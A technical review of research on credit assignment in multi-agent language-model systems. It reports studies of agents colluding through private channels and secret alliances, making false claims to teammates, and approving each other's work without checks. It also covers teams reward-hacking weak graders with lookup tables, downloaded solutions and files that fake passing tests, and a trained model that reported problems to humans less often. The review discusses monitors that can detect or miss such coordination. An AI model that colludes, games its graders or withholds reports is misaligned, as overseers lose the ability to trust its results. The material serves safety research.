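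The significance tests in the paper's appendix support this reading. The private channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31 on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19 (one-sided p = 0.25). It raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion as appearing mainly in communication.

They then ran GPT-4.1-mini with 50 random seeds instead of 10 and found that the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (95% interval: 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because its advantage was high in the first experiment, and they present the result as exploratory. Among 19 models, one could easily look unusual by chance, but chance in the first 10 seeds alone would not explain an effect that persisted over 50.

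Even the rise in collusive talk may partly reflect ordinary cooperation. One message the paper cites as an example of unprompted collusion proposes that two agents avoid duplicate tasks and cover more ground, which the joint objective rewards. The private channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

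Three people read 36 of the conversations to check the judge's ratings. The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less well on two more specific questions about influencing other agents (0.37 and 0.42).

### Plans without matching actions

The prompted result is much stronger, but it shows that most models favor a subgroup when instructed to, not that they would do so without the instruction. No model trained on these rewards, so the result also doesn't show how training on them would affect behavior.

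Some models that received the instruction planned to collude but then didn't choose the actions that would have benefited them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". When two copies of Kimi K2 tried to collude over software tickets, choosing first barely helped them, and they didn't take the better tickets that were available. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the rise in collusive talk and the coalition advantage was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it, and neither value differed reliably from zero.

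A monitor that reads only messages may flag a plan that has no effect. One that looks only at results can miss failed attempts and may mistake a lucky choice for collusion.

A coalition's success depended on what its members controlled. In the hospital task, most agents each ran one department, while one agent, the provisioner, distributed supplies. The researchers told some coalitions to increase their own reward without lowering the team's. Coalitions that included the provisioner had an average regret of 0.02 to 0.08, where 0 is the best possible result, while the whole system's regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09. Coalitions of departments alone averaged 0.20 to 0.32.

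The provisioner's coalition did not change the team's score, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the coalition. When the instruction was to damage the whole system, coalitions that included the provisioner raised the system's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of departments alone raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with two GPT models and to 0.07 with Kimi K2. These results come from only five random seeds per condition, but they support closer monitoring of agents that control shared resources.

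Nakamura and colleagues also tested two countermeasures. In one, a second model monitored the private channel and reported coordination to the whole team. Over 40 seeds, this cut the coalition advantage of agents told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42 (p = 0.014). The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, so it would also flag two agents that were only trying to avoid duplicate work.

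The other countermeasure gave every agent a reliable record for checking teammates' claims. Agents accepted a false claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none with it, although the colluders kept making false claims. This protects against collusion that depends on misleading others, but not against two agents that divide the best tasks between themselves.

*Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests adapting other measures from human institutions, including penalties, leniency for those who report collusion, and changes to market rules. Penalties require knowing which agents were responsible, and the paper lists attribution as an open problem. Designers can avoid this difficulty by changing the payoffs so that agents gain nothing from colluding. Foxabbott and colleagues report three interventions on the game that reduced collusion.

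### Gains and losses in games with individual scores

Zeng and Rudzicz studied games in which each agent plays for its own score, so the agents have individual stakes that a shared reward would remove. Four small models played each game, and two of them could form an alliance with a secret tool, which was either a private channel or strategic advice that only the two allies could see.

In the card game Liar's Bar, players put down cards and may lie about what they are. Only the next player can challenge a claim, and losing a challenge can eliminate a player. In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. They can also freeze a neighbor for five steps. The table gives the players' average scores per game before and after the alliance formed, and their scores in the later games when nobody had a tool.

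| Game and tool | Allies before | Allies after | Allies, no tool | Others before | Others after | Others, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, private channel | 10.33 | 31.80 | 8.65 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 3.89 |
| Liar's Bar, advice | 11.88 | 21.89 | 8.65 | 2.36 | 3.08 | 3.89 |
| Cleanup, private channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.96 | 5.54 | 0.32 | 5.84 |
| Cleanup, advice | 6.35 | 6.61 | 5.62 | 6.19 | 0.06 | 6.30 |

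The two games had opposite results. In Liar's Bar, the allies' scores tripled when they had a private channel, while the other players' scores hardly changed. The allies challenged 98% of the time before the alliance and 31% of the time afterward, and most of their private messages contained promises not to challenge each other.

In Cleanup, the allies gained little or nothing, but the other players' scores fell sharply. When the allies had a private channel, the four players' combined score fell by half, from about 24.7 to 12.4. The allies froze players as often as before, which suggests that they redirected their attacks toward the players outside the alliance. Those players also almost stopped cleaning the river.

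Zeng and Rudzicz apply the definition of weak collusion to both games, but the private channel doesn't clearly meet both of its conditions in either. In Liar's Bar, the allies gained without an obvious loss to the others, who were already scoring below their no-tool level before the alliance. In Cleanup, the others lost heavily, but the allies did no better than they had without a tool. A developer who looked for collusion by checking which agents had gained would have missed Cleanup, where the damage was greater. The games used only three random seeds. The advice also told the allies how to favor each other, so the results are weaker evidence of what they would have done on their own.

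In a separate experiment, twelve models could accept or refuse the tools. Ten accepted both at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described them as secret and unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but they accepted the same private channel 58% and 100% of the time, respectively, when its description was neutral.

The wording also affected three of the four newer models. When the offer called the private channel unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it in 10% of trials or fewer, whereas Claude Opus 5 accepted it every time. All four always accepted the neutral offer, but it left out the harm to other players, so accepting it is weaker evidence of a willingness to collude than accepting the unfair offer.

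An alliance also needed the partner's consent. GPT-4.1 accepted every unfair offer of a private channel, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 70% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 30% of the alliances that GPT-4.1 sought formed.

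## When the whole team learns to please a weak grader

If a grader makes mistakes, all the agents in a team can earn more reward by producing work that scores higher than it deserves, which is a form of reward hacking. Unlike collusion by a subgroup, this leaves no teammate worse off, so comparing the agents' rewards will not reveal it.

### How credit passes on the grader's errors

Let T be the score a perfect grader would give and E the actual grader's error, so that G = T + E. A difference reward subtracts the grader's score for the team without agent i, which contains an error of its own:

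Dᵢ = (T − T₋ᵢ) + (E − E₋ᵢ)

The first bracket is the agent's effect on the real result, and the second is its effect on the grader's error. The credit counts both equally, so an agent that adds a false claim the grader believes receives full credit for the increase in the score. Shapley values split into the same two parts. Better credit assignment removes the noise that teammates add, but it measures an agent's contribution to the error as accurately as its contribution to the real result.

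Grader errors that no agent can influence, such as an extra 0.2 on every score, cancel out, but they would not have misdirected a shared reward either.

Suppose two agents can either work honestly or endorse a polished wrong answer. The grader gives 0.8 if both work honestly, 1.0 if both endorse the wrong answer, and 0.5 if they disagree. An agent working alone would score 0.6 for honest work and 0.7 for the polished wrong answer.

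| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Shared reward | Agent 1's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Endorses | Honest | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Honest | Endorses | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Endorses | Endorses | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Both rewards are highest when both agents endorse the wrong answer. Under either reward, agent 1 loses 0.3 by switching to the wrong answer if agent 2 is honest, but gains 0.5 if agent 2 also endorses the wrong answer.

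Honest work is also stable here, because an agent that switches to the wrong answer alone earns less reward. If agent 2 endorses the wrong answer with probability q, switching changes agent 1's expected reward by 0.5q − 0.3(1 − q), which is positive once q exceeds 0.375. Above that level, training pushes both agents toward the wrong answer under either reward. The amount of noise can affect how quickly they get there or whether they cross the threshold by chance, but it doesn't change the threshold.

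Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over all randomized policies, a substitute that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards has the same expected value under every policy. Computing a valid difference reward from a hackable score does not make the score unhackable.

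### Three credit rules under one weak grader

In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Andrew Park tested whether the credit rule matters in practice. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own adapter, solved programming problems in a chat that their prompt described as private. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, read the chat and the final code and gave a score from 0 to 1. It never saw the tests, which a separate program ran. Park recorded the test results but did not use them in training.

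One set of teams trained on the shared reward. In a second set, the grader also scored each agent's contribution. A third set used counterfactual credit modeled on COMA, where an agent's credit is the grader's score minus the score after resampling that agent's contribution. Park trained each version and a single agent for 240 steps with five random seeds, then tested them on 50 new problems. Overpayment is the grader's score minus the true pass rate, and the ± values are standard errors.

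| Training | True pass rate | Grader's score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, per-agent grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Counterfactual credit reduced overpayment by 0.22 compared with shared reward, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. Of that reduction, 0.12 comes from a lower score from the grader and 0.10 from a higher pass rate. The difference in pass rate is five problems out of 50, or 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

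The grader's mistakes were mostly scores that were too high for failing code. Across all the test runs, it gave failing code an average of 0.61 and passing code 0.73. Failing programs that scored at least 0.5 made up 40.5% of all cases, while correct programs that scored below 0.5 made up 1.3%. Since about half the programs failed, roughly four in five failing programs received 0.5 or more. One program failed every test, but the grader gave it 0.8 and praised the team's discussion and peer review.

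Park also looked for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the untrained model. This changed the grader's score by at most 0.03 in the three-agent teams, which Park takes as evidence of little free-riding. But replacing an idle agent would also barely change the score, so the test doesn't show that every agent contributed.

Another test compared what agents contributed alone and in the team, and Park found no rule under which they systematically held back. The single agent, which had no teammates, scored 0.33 on this measure, within the teams' range of 0.26 to 0.43. Finally, a text classifier that Park calls a collusion probe could tell runs with high overpayment from runs with low overpayment with 67% to 74% accuracy. It was most accurate for the single agent, so it must be detecting something other than coordination.

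### Why the rule may have mattered

If a valid difference reward has the same optimum as a shared reward, the teams should eventually learn to exploit the grader equally well. Counterfactual credit may have slowed that learning. This is consistent with the lower score from the grader, and with the higher pass rate if further training on the grader's score damages real performance. Noise could also slow the learning, because the credit depends on a comparison with resampled text.

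But slow progress should not make the grader's score fall. Under counterfactual credit, the grader's score on new problems exceeded the true pass rate by 0.10 at step 120 but by only 0.03 at step 240. The true pass rate stayed at 0.60, so the grader's score must have fallen from about 0.70 to 0.63. This could be due to chance or poor transfer from the training problems, but the training formula could also explain it.

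According to Park's description, the credit does not replace the team's advantage but multiplies it:

push on agent i = team's advantage × agent i's credit

When a run's advantage and an agent's credit are both negative, their product is positive, so training reinforces text that made a bad run worse. For example, if a run scores 0.3 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its advantage is −1.5. If resampling one agent's contribution would have raised the score to 0.5, that agent's credit is −0.2, and multiplying the two gives a push of +0.3.

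| Run's score | Agent's effect on the score | Push under the product | Push under a difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the group mean | Raised it | Up | Up |
| Above the group mean | Lowered it | Down | Down |
| Below the group mean | Raised it | Down | Up |
| Below the group mean | Lowered it | Up | Down |

The errors don't average out. If an agent's teammates do average work, the product is on average proportional to the square of the message's effect, so unusually bad messages are treated the same as unusually good ones. Suppose a good message scores 0.8 and a bad one scores 0.4. If the agent writes them equally often, both receive the same push and the agent learns no preference. If it writes the good message 80% of the time, the average score is 0.72. The bad message is then four times as far from the average as the good one and receives 16 times the push, so training would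 return the agent to an even mix.

If the code follows this formula, counterfactual credit may have kept the team from exploiting the grader by failing to optimize the grader's score. The team still learned something, since the true pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, compared with 0.15 under shared reward.

The formula also changes the other two rules. A per-agent grade between 0 and 1 cannot reverse the sign of the team's advantage, so it only changes the size of the update. In a below-average run, the agent with the highest grade therefore receives the largest penalty. This doesn't train agents to raise their own grades, as Park suggests, and it may explain why the result was so close to shared reward's.

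Even plain subtraction might not have been valid in this chat, because Park's comparison keeps the replies teammates wrote after reading the message it replaces.

The project's best-supported finding is that this implementation of counterfactual credit reduced excess reward in this setting. A single student project with one pair of models and 50 test problems cannot establish that counterfactual credit prevents reward hacking. Park did not test the teams on the new problems before training, so it is unclear how much of the excess reward came from training. Another result, on whether agents behaved differently when they believed the chat was private, looked clear after 120 steps but disappeared with more seeds and training.

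A stronger test would be to train directly on the difference reward and compare the teams' true pass rates when they reach the same score from the grader. If those rates were equal, counterfactual credit would only have delayed the exploitation of the grader.

### Credit rules that leave out part of the score

Some credit rules reduce reward hacking by changing which behavior is optimal. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The test-writing step earned a reward for correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered, and the coding step earned one for passing those tests.

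Ordinary training credited the test-writing step with both rewards, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. MONA credited each step only with its own reward. Separate high-quality tests showed that it solved more of the real problem, although its measured reward was lower. In a team with a tester and a coder, a shared reward for passing the tester's tests would give the tester the same incentive to write easy ones.

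MONA works because it doesn't use the later score to train the earlier step, whereas a valid difference reward does. The drawback is that the tester no longer learns from how useful its tests turn out to be. Their usefulness affects its training only if the grader of that step predicts it.

Using reruns to credit a step can bring the problem back. In another task, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality before deciding whether to approve them. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewrite by the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it, the model learned to convey nationality through the rewrite's tone. C3 also values a message by what later agents do with it, so assigning credit accurately would not protect against a grader that rewards the wrong outcome.

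In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) kept the same imperfect grader of reasoning steps but changed how its scores were combined. When each step received the sum of all later scores, training collapsed early, and the model learned to write highly rated preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Using the lowest later score instead largely avoided this and gave results comparable to training on checked answers. Adding highly rated steps can raise a sum but not a minimum. This experiment also used a single model, but a developer who sums a coach's scores for a team's actions could face the same problem.

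### Grades from teammates

When the agents themselves give the grades, as in SEPO, they can gain unearned reward more directly. Suppose two agents rate each other from 0 to 10, and the total is the team reward. Each agent can raise its own reward by rating the other higher, so training favors high ratings whatever the quality of the work. A difference reward with a fixed comparison gives the same incentive. If each agent instead earns only the rating it receives, rating a teammate highly brings no direct gain, although agents that meet repeatedly could still trade high ratings.

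Inflated self-assessment has already appeared in a setup with one model and a separate judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict the output of computer environments could raise the judge's score by inserting phrases that praised its own prediction. The fix was to take part of the reward from a rule-based check that these phrases could not affect.

Peer grades can still carry useful information when agents are not training on them. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents rated one another's answers. On a test of truthfulness, the peer scores tracked accuracy better than self-scores did. But showing the agents' identities affected the ratings, and some agents graded more harshly than others.

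In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents can drift into approving each other's work without checking it. Two agents each solved a task and then accepted or rejected the other's result. The rules let an agent accept only after it had received the complete log of its partner's work, but the message limit was too short to send one. The agents earned 10 points each time they accepted correct work or rejected incorrect work.

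If the partner is right with probability p, accepting without the log earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The partner was right 87% of the time, so accepting without the log was worth 8.7 points, even though it broke the rule, and rejecting was worth 1.3. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but the agents kept the feedback from earlier rounds in memory. Neither agent accepted without the log in the first round, but over ten rounds both did so 65% of the time.

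A penalty for accepting wrong work would have to be very large to correct this. With rewards of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the extra penalty has to exceed

(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

which is about 11 when p is 0.87 and grows without limit as the partner becomes more reliable. Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents on whether the log had arrived. Without it, rejecting earned 0 and accepting earned −1, whatever the quality of the work. Mutual acceptance without the log fell to 1%, while success on the agents' own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When the channel could carry the log and it arrived, the trained agents accepted the work 92.3% of the time, so they had not simply learned to reject everything.

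Credit assignment helped the agents learn from the corrected reward. One version trained only their reviewing and communication, not the steps that solved their own tasks. After four updates, its mutual acceptance was 25.0% over six rounds, compared with 8.3% for the full method. Its task success was lower, at 80.8% compared with 86.7%. The method depends on a check that agents can't influence, which is harder to build when judging the evidence requires expertise.

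### Exploits in larger teams

Zarov and colleagues had to repair their graders repeatedly while training teams of up to nine agents on a shared reward. They made 305 fixes to the training environments, some for exploits and others for ordinary faults. In one task, an agent that was supposed to help build a C compiler stored the outputs of an existing compiler in a lookup table. The table scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

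When developers blocked one exploit, agents often found another. After the developers removed solutions from the version history of some programming tasks, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the original repository or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues did not compare credit rules, so these cases don't show that shared reward encourages more exploitation than other schemes. A valid difference reward would also have credited the agent that found the download.

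An exploit can also spread without further training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained a small model that learned to add a file making failed tests appear to pass. They showed its submissions for other tasks to models that had not trained with it. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 51.5% of its own submissions after seeing three of these, and in 84.9% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. In the example with the polished wrong answer, this kind of copying could push a team past the threshold at which training favors the exploit.

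### More effective, less aligned

A team may also do well on the goal its grader measures by neglecting another goal that the grader doesn't measure. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks, scoring business results and ethics separately. For the consulting tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models.

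With Claude Opus 4.1, consulting teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, both on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, often ignored ethical problems that a single agent considered when handling the whole task. Agents that objected could lose influence because teammates stopped emailing them. In one software run, a reviewer approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced algorithm.

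With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in consulting (0.045) and in a hospital task (0.007), but it stayed at 0.14 in the news recommendation task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues did not train the teams or vary their credit, so the gap came from how the agents worked together under their instructions.

Training on the business score alone could make the problem worse. If an agent's objection lowers that score by 0.2 but prevents serious harm, the agent's difference reward is still −0.2. Shared reward discourages the objection just as much on average.

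Zarov and colleagues found a related change in their trained model. Throughout training, it almost always refused to take harmful actions itself, but it became less likely to report problems to humans in two of three test scenarios, an AI takeover and a cyberattack. They suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the team, but they did not test that explanation.

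## Rewards in orchestrator-worker systems

An orchestrator chooses its workers' tasks, so a worker's results depend on the task it received as well as on how well it did it. Suppose an orchestrator has to find out which of forty companies changed auditors last year. It asks one worker for the companies' share prices, and the worker returns them all correctly. It asks another to check a company that has never published accounts, and the worker finds nothing. The orchestrator made both mistakes by assigning a useless task and an impossible one, but if the team fails and every agent trains on that result, the update also makes the first worker's accurate lookups less probable.

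The number of workers also varies from run to run. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes systems in which the orchestrator creates workers during the run and gives each one a role, a model, tools and a subtask. One attempt at the auditor question might use two workers, and the next might use nine. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but the ninth worker has no counterpart in the smaller team, and even the first worker may have a different subtask in each attempt.

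Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a worker, who gets a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot avoided the problem of crediting workers by not training them. For the model in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it froze the workers' weights and treated their reports as observations, like the pages a search tool returns. Only the orchestrator learned, from the reward

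r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating workers, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks the workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ decline to zero during training.

The first bonus addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate well may score lower when it delegates, so training on the result alone can discourage delegation. But a bonus for creating workers can lead to pseudo-parallelism, where the orchestrator creates many workers without dividing the job usefully. Moonshot added the second bonus to prevent this.

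To see how far the second bonus helps, suppose both weights start at 0.2, and the orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time when it works alone and 55% of the time when it first tries to divide the work.

| What the orchestrator does | Result | Bonus for workers | Bonus for finished subtasks | Early reward | Reward without bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
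| Divides the job, and workers finish 90% of subtasks | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Creates workers with impossible subtasks, then works alone | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Creates workers with trivial subtasks, then works alone | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With the second bonus, impossible subtasks earn less than a real division of the job, but trivial subtasks earn more. Once the bonuses are gone, a real division earns the most only if training has raised its success rate above 60%.

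Moonshot's choice of training tasks and step limits gives the orchestrator a stronger reason to divide the work. It wrote tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the limits, and it measured the length of a run in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start four workers, and each worker takes ten, the stage counts as 11 critical steps. If one worker takes 37 steps and the others take one each, the stage counts as 38. An orchestrator that hands out trivial subtasks still has to do the real work itself, so it will run out of steps on a long task. However, this measure doesn't discourage adding idle workers to a useful team. In the first example, a fifth worker that takes two steps would use extra computing power but leave the count at 11.

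The table compares the trained swarm with the same model working alone.

| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web-search questions) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from giving each worker its own context, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. A single agent that discarded its old search history scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot also designed its internal test to favor parallel work. On WideSearch, the swarm took at most a third as long as the single agent to reach a given score, and sometimes less than a quarter as long.

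Accuracy and parallelism both rose during training. Kimi's announcement of the model describes pseudo-parallelism as a form of reward hacking that the second bonus prevents. However, Moonshot did not publish a comparison with and without the bonuses, or the share of workers that did useful work, so the published results don't show how often pseudo-parallelism occurred or how much the bonus reduced it.

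### Training the workers as well

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained an orchestrator and a worker with separate weights, using a method they call M-GRPO. The orchestrator can call the worker several times in one run. For outputs in a valid format, the rewards are

orchestrator: 0.1 · format + 0.9 · team's answer correct

worker: 0.1 · format + 0.4 · team's answer correct + 0.5 · grade for its report

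A language model grades how well the worker did its subtask, so the worker trains only partly on the team's result. An output in an invalid format earns zero.

If the grade is either 0 or 1, a good report earns 1.0 when the team succeeds and 0.6 when it fails, while a poor report earns 0.5 and 0.1. If these four cases are equally common, the average reward is 0.55. Training then slightly reinforces a good report even when the team fails, and slightly discourages a poor one even when the team succeeds. Hong and colleagues call this balance crucial, warning that too much weight on the grade would let workers pursue quality that doesn't help the team. They report no test of other weights, so this risk is an assumption in their work.

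Because the number of worker calls varies, M-GRPO uses exactly eight worker records from each attempt. It duplicates records at random if there are fewer than eight and drops them at random if there are more. A report from an attempt with one call therefore appears eight times in the update, while each report from an attempt with eight calls appears once. This gives every attempt the same total weight, but a vague report that leads the orchestrator to call the worker again can receive less of the blame, because the extra records reduce its share of the update.

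Hong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of web research questions, using Qwen3-30B models. Training both agents gave better results than training only the orchestrator with the worker frozen, which beat training a single agent. They present these results as curves, without a table of final scores. The curves average three test runs of each checkpoint, so they don't show how much results would vary between separate training runs. The worker trained on both the team's result and the grades, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them produced the gain.

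### One baseline for agents that act at different times

M-GRPO compares the orchestrator's rewards with one another and, separately, the worker's. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) investigates what can go wrong when all agents share the same reward average and standard deviation. In its search team, a verifier calls a search agent if it decides the team needs more evidence, and otherwise calls an agent that writes the answer. All three train on whether the final answer is right, but the search agent acts only in some runs, which may be the ones where the team is struggling.

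Suppose the team attempts a question five times and is right four times. The average score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. In two of these attempts, one right and one wrong, the verifier calls the search agent.

| Statistics used | Search agent's advantage, right answer | Search agent's advantage, wrong answer | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attempts | +0.5 | −2 | 2.125 |
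| The two attempts with a search | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Feng and colleagues prove that the mean squared size of agent k's update contains the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the team's average and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are the same statistics for the occasions on which agent k acted. Using the agent's own statistics makes this factor 1. That is the change they propose.

They also show that the update can grow without limit if the factor does. But with pass-or-fail scores, the factor can't exceed the number of attempts minus one. Their search experiments used five attempts per question, so the mismatch could at most double the typical length of an agent's update. Any larger spikes in their training records must have another cause as well.

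The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of search questions.

| Model | Weights | One baseline for all | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The large gap in the last row arose because that team stopped calling its search agent. Feng and colleagues report an overall relative gain of 15.2% on search, but without this team the gain is about 5%. On mathematics, separate baselines raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.5 points.

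The 7-billion-parameter team was retrained with only one of the two statistics changed at a time. Using each agent's own average raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, and using its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%. Both results make it less likely that the collapse was a chance event unrelated to the baseline.

The search agent became inactive because the verifier stopped calling it, not because it learned to return less. It was never rewarded for being idle. But an agent that receives no calls produces no text to train on, so it can't improve enough for the verifier to start calling it again.

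### Adding each worker's marginal credit

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method that adds two individual scores to the team reward. Agent m's reward is

Rₘ = α · G + β · creditₘ + γ · toolₘ

A worker's credit is a removal credit, which SHARP computes by masking that worker's part of the run. The method takes its name from the Shapley value but doesn't average over different teams. The planner, which acts as the orchestrator, receives

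planner's credit = λ · average of max(creditₘ, 0) over the workers

SHARP keeps the other agents' interactions when it masks a worker, so it has the same weakness as deleting a plan from a finished run. A worker may get no credit for a finding that a later message repeats, and this can change which behavior training favors.

The planner's bonus depends on the average removal credit of its workers, so it discourages pseudo-parallelism. If one worker has a credit of 1, adding three workers with no effect reduces the average to 0.25. But the bonus also discourages useful backup, because redundant workers have little removal credit. If two workers each find a necessary fact 90% of the time, independently of each other, removing one lowers the chance of finding it only from 99% to 90%.

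| Plan | Team's expected score | Workers' average credit |
|---|---|---|
| One worker looks for the fact | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two workers look for the same fact | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The planner gets a higher reward for the less reliable plan unless the weight on the planner's bonus (β · λ) is less than a ninth of the weight on the team reward.

The main text and the appendix also define the tool score differently. The main text averages the validity of an agent's tool calls, so an agent with one successful call can't gain by making more. An agent that makes no calls scores zero, which rewards one needless call. The algorithm in the appendix adds up the scores instead of averaging them. If the code did the same, every additional successful call would raise the score.

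SHARP trains one Qwen3-8B model to act as both planner and workers. It compares this system with a single agent and with MATPO, which trains a planner and workers without marginal credit.

| Training | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

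More than half of SHARP's 1.75-point average lead over MATPO comes from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several connected facts. Adding credit only for the planner raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 47.00% to 47.60%, adding credit only for the workers raised it to 48.00%, and adding both raised it to 50.76%. The two kinds of credit may reinforce each other, but the comparison does not show how much scores vary between training runs.

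*Who Deserves the Reward?* also counts workers as useful if their credit was positive and harmful if it was negative. With SHARP, the share of useful workers rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share of harmful ones fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. The remaining 83% or so had no measured effect on the score, but this doesn't show that they were free-riding. A worker also gets zero credit if it duplicates a teammate's finding, does a useless task well, or takes part in a run that would have failed anyway.

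### Shielding helpful workers from blame

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use a judge to decide which workers should share the credit or blame for the team's result. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains the orchestrator on the team's advantage A. For each worker, a language model reads the subtask, the report, the evidence the worker found and the correct answer. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, without seeing whether the team succeeded. The worker's signal is then

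helpful: max(A, 0)

neutral: A

harmful: min(A, 0)

In one example, the task was to find the number of extras (runs not scored off the bat) in a cricket match that the question described only indirectly. The orchestrator gave five workers one candidate match each. Four ruled theirs out, and the fifth found the right match, which had 34 extras. Reports that correctly rule out plausible candidates can count as helpful even though they don't contain the answer.

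Now suppose the orchestrator had added up the extras wrongly. With a shared signal, the five workers would all have been penalized for its mistake, whereas LEAD-RL would leave their helpful reports alone. Or suppose one worker had given a false account of its match, but the orchestrator had checked the scorecard and still answered correctly. A shared signal would have reinforced the false report. With an advantage of +1 for success and −1 for failure, the four cases are:

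| Worker's report | Team's result | Shared signal | LEAD-RL's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Success | +1 | +1 |
| Helpful | Failure | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Success | +1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Failure | −1 | −1 |

The rule also separates some of the orchestrator's mistakes from the workers'. The judge assesses whether a report advances the research, so perfect work on a useless task is usually labeled neutral. An honest failure at an impossible task is also labeled neutral, because a harmful label requires a materially misleading claim. But neutral workers still receive the team's full signal, so they share the blame for bad assignments.

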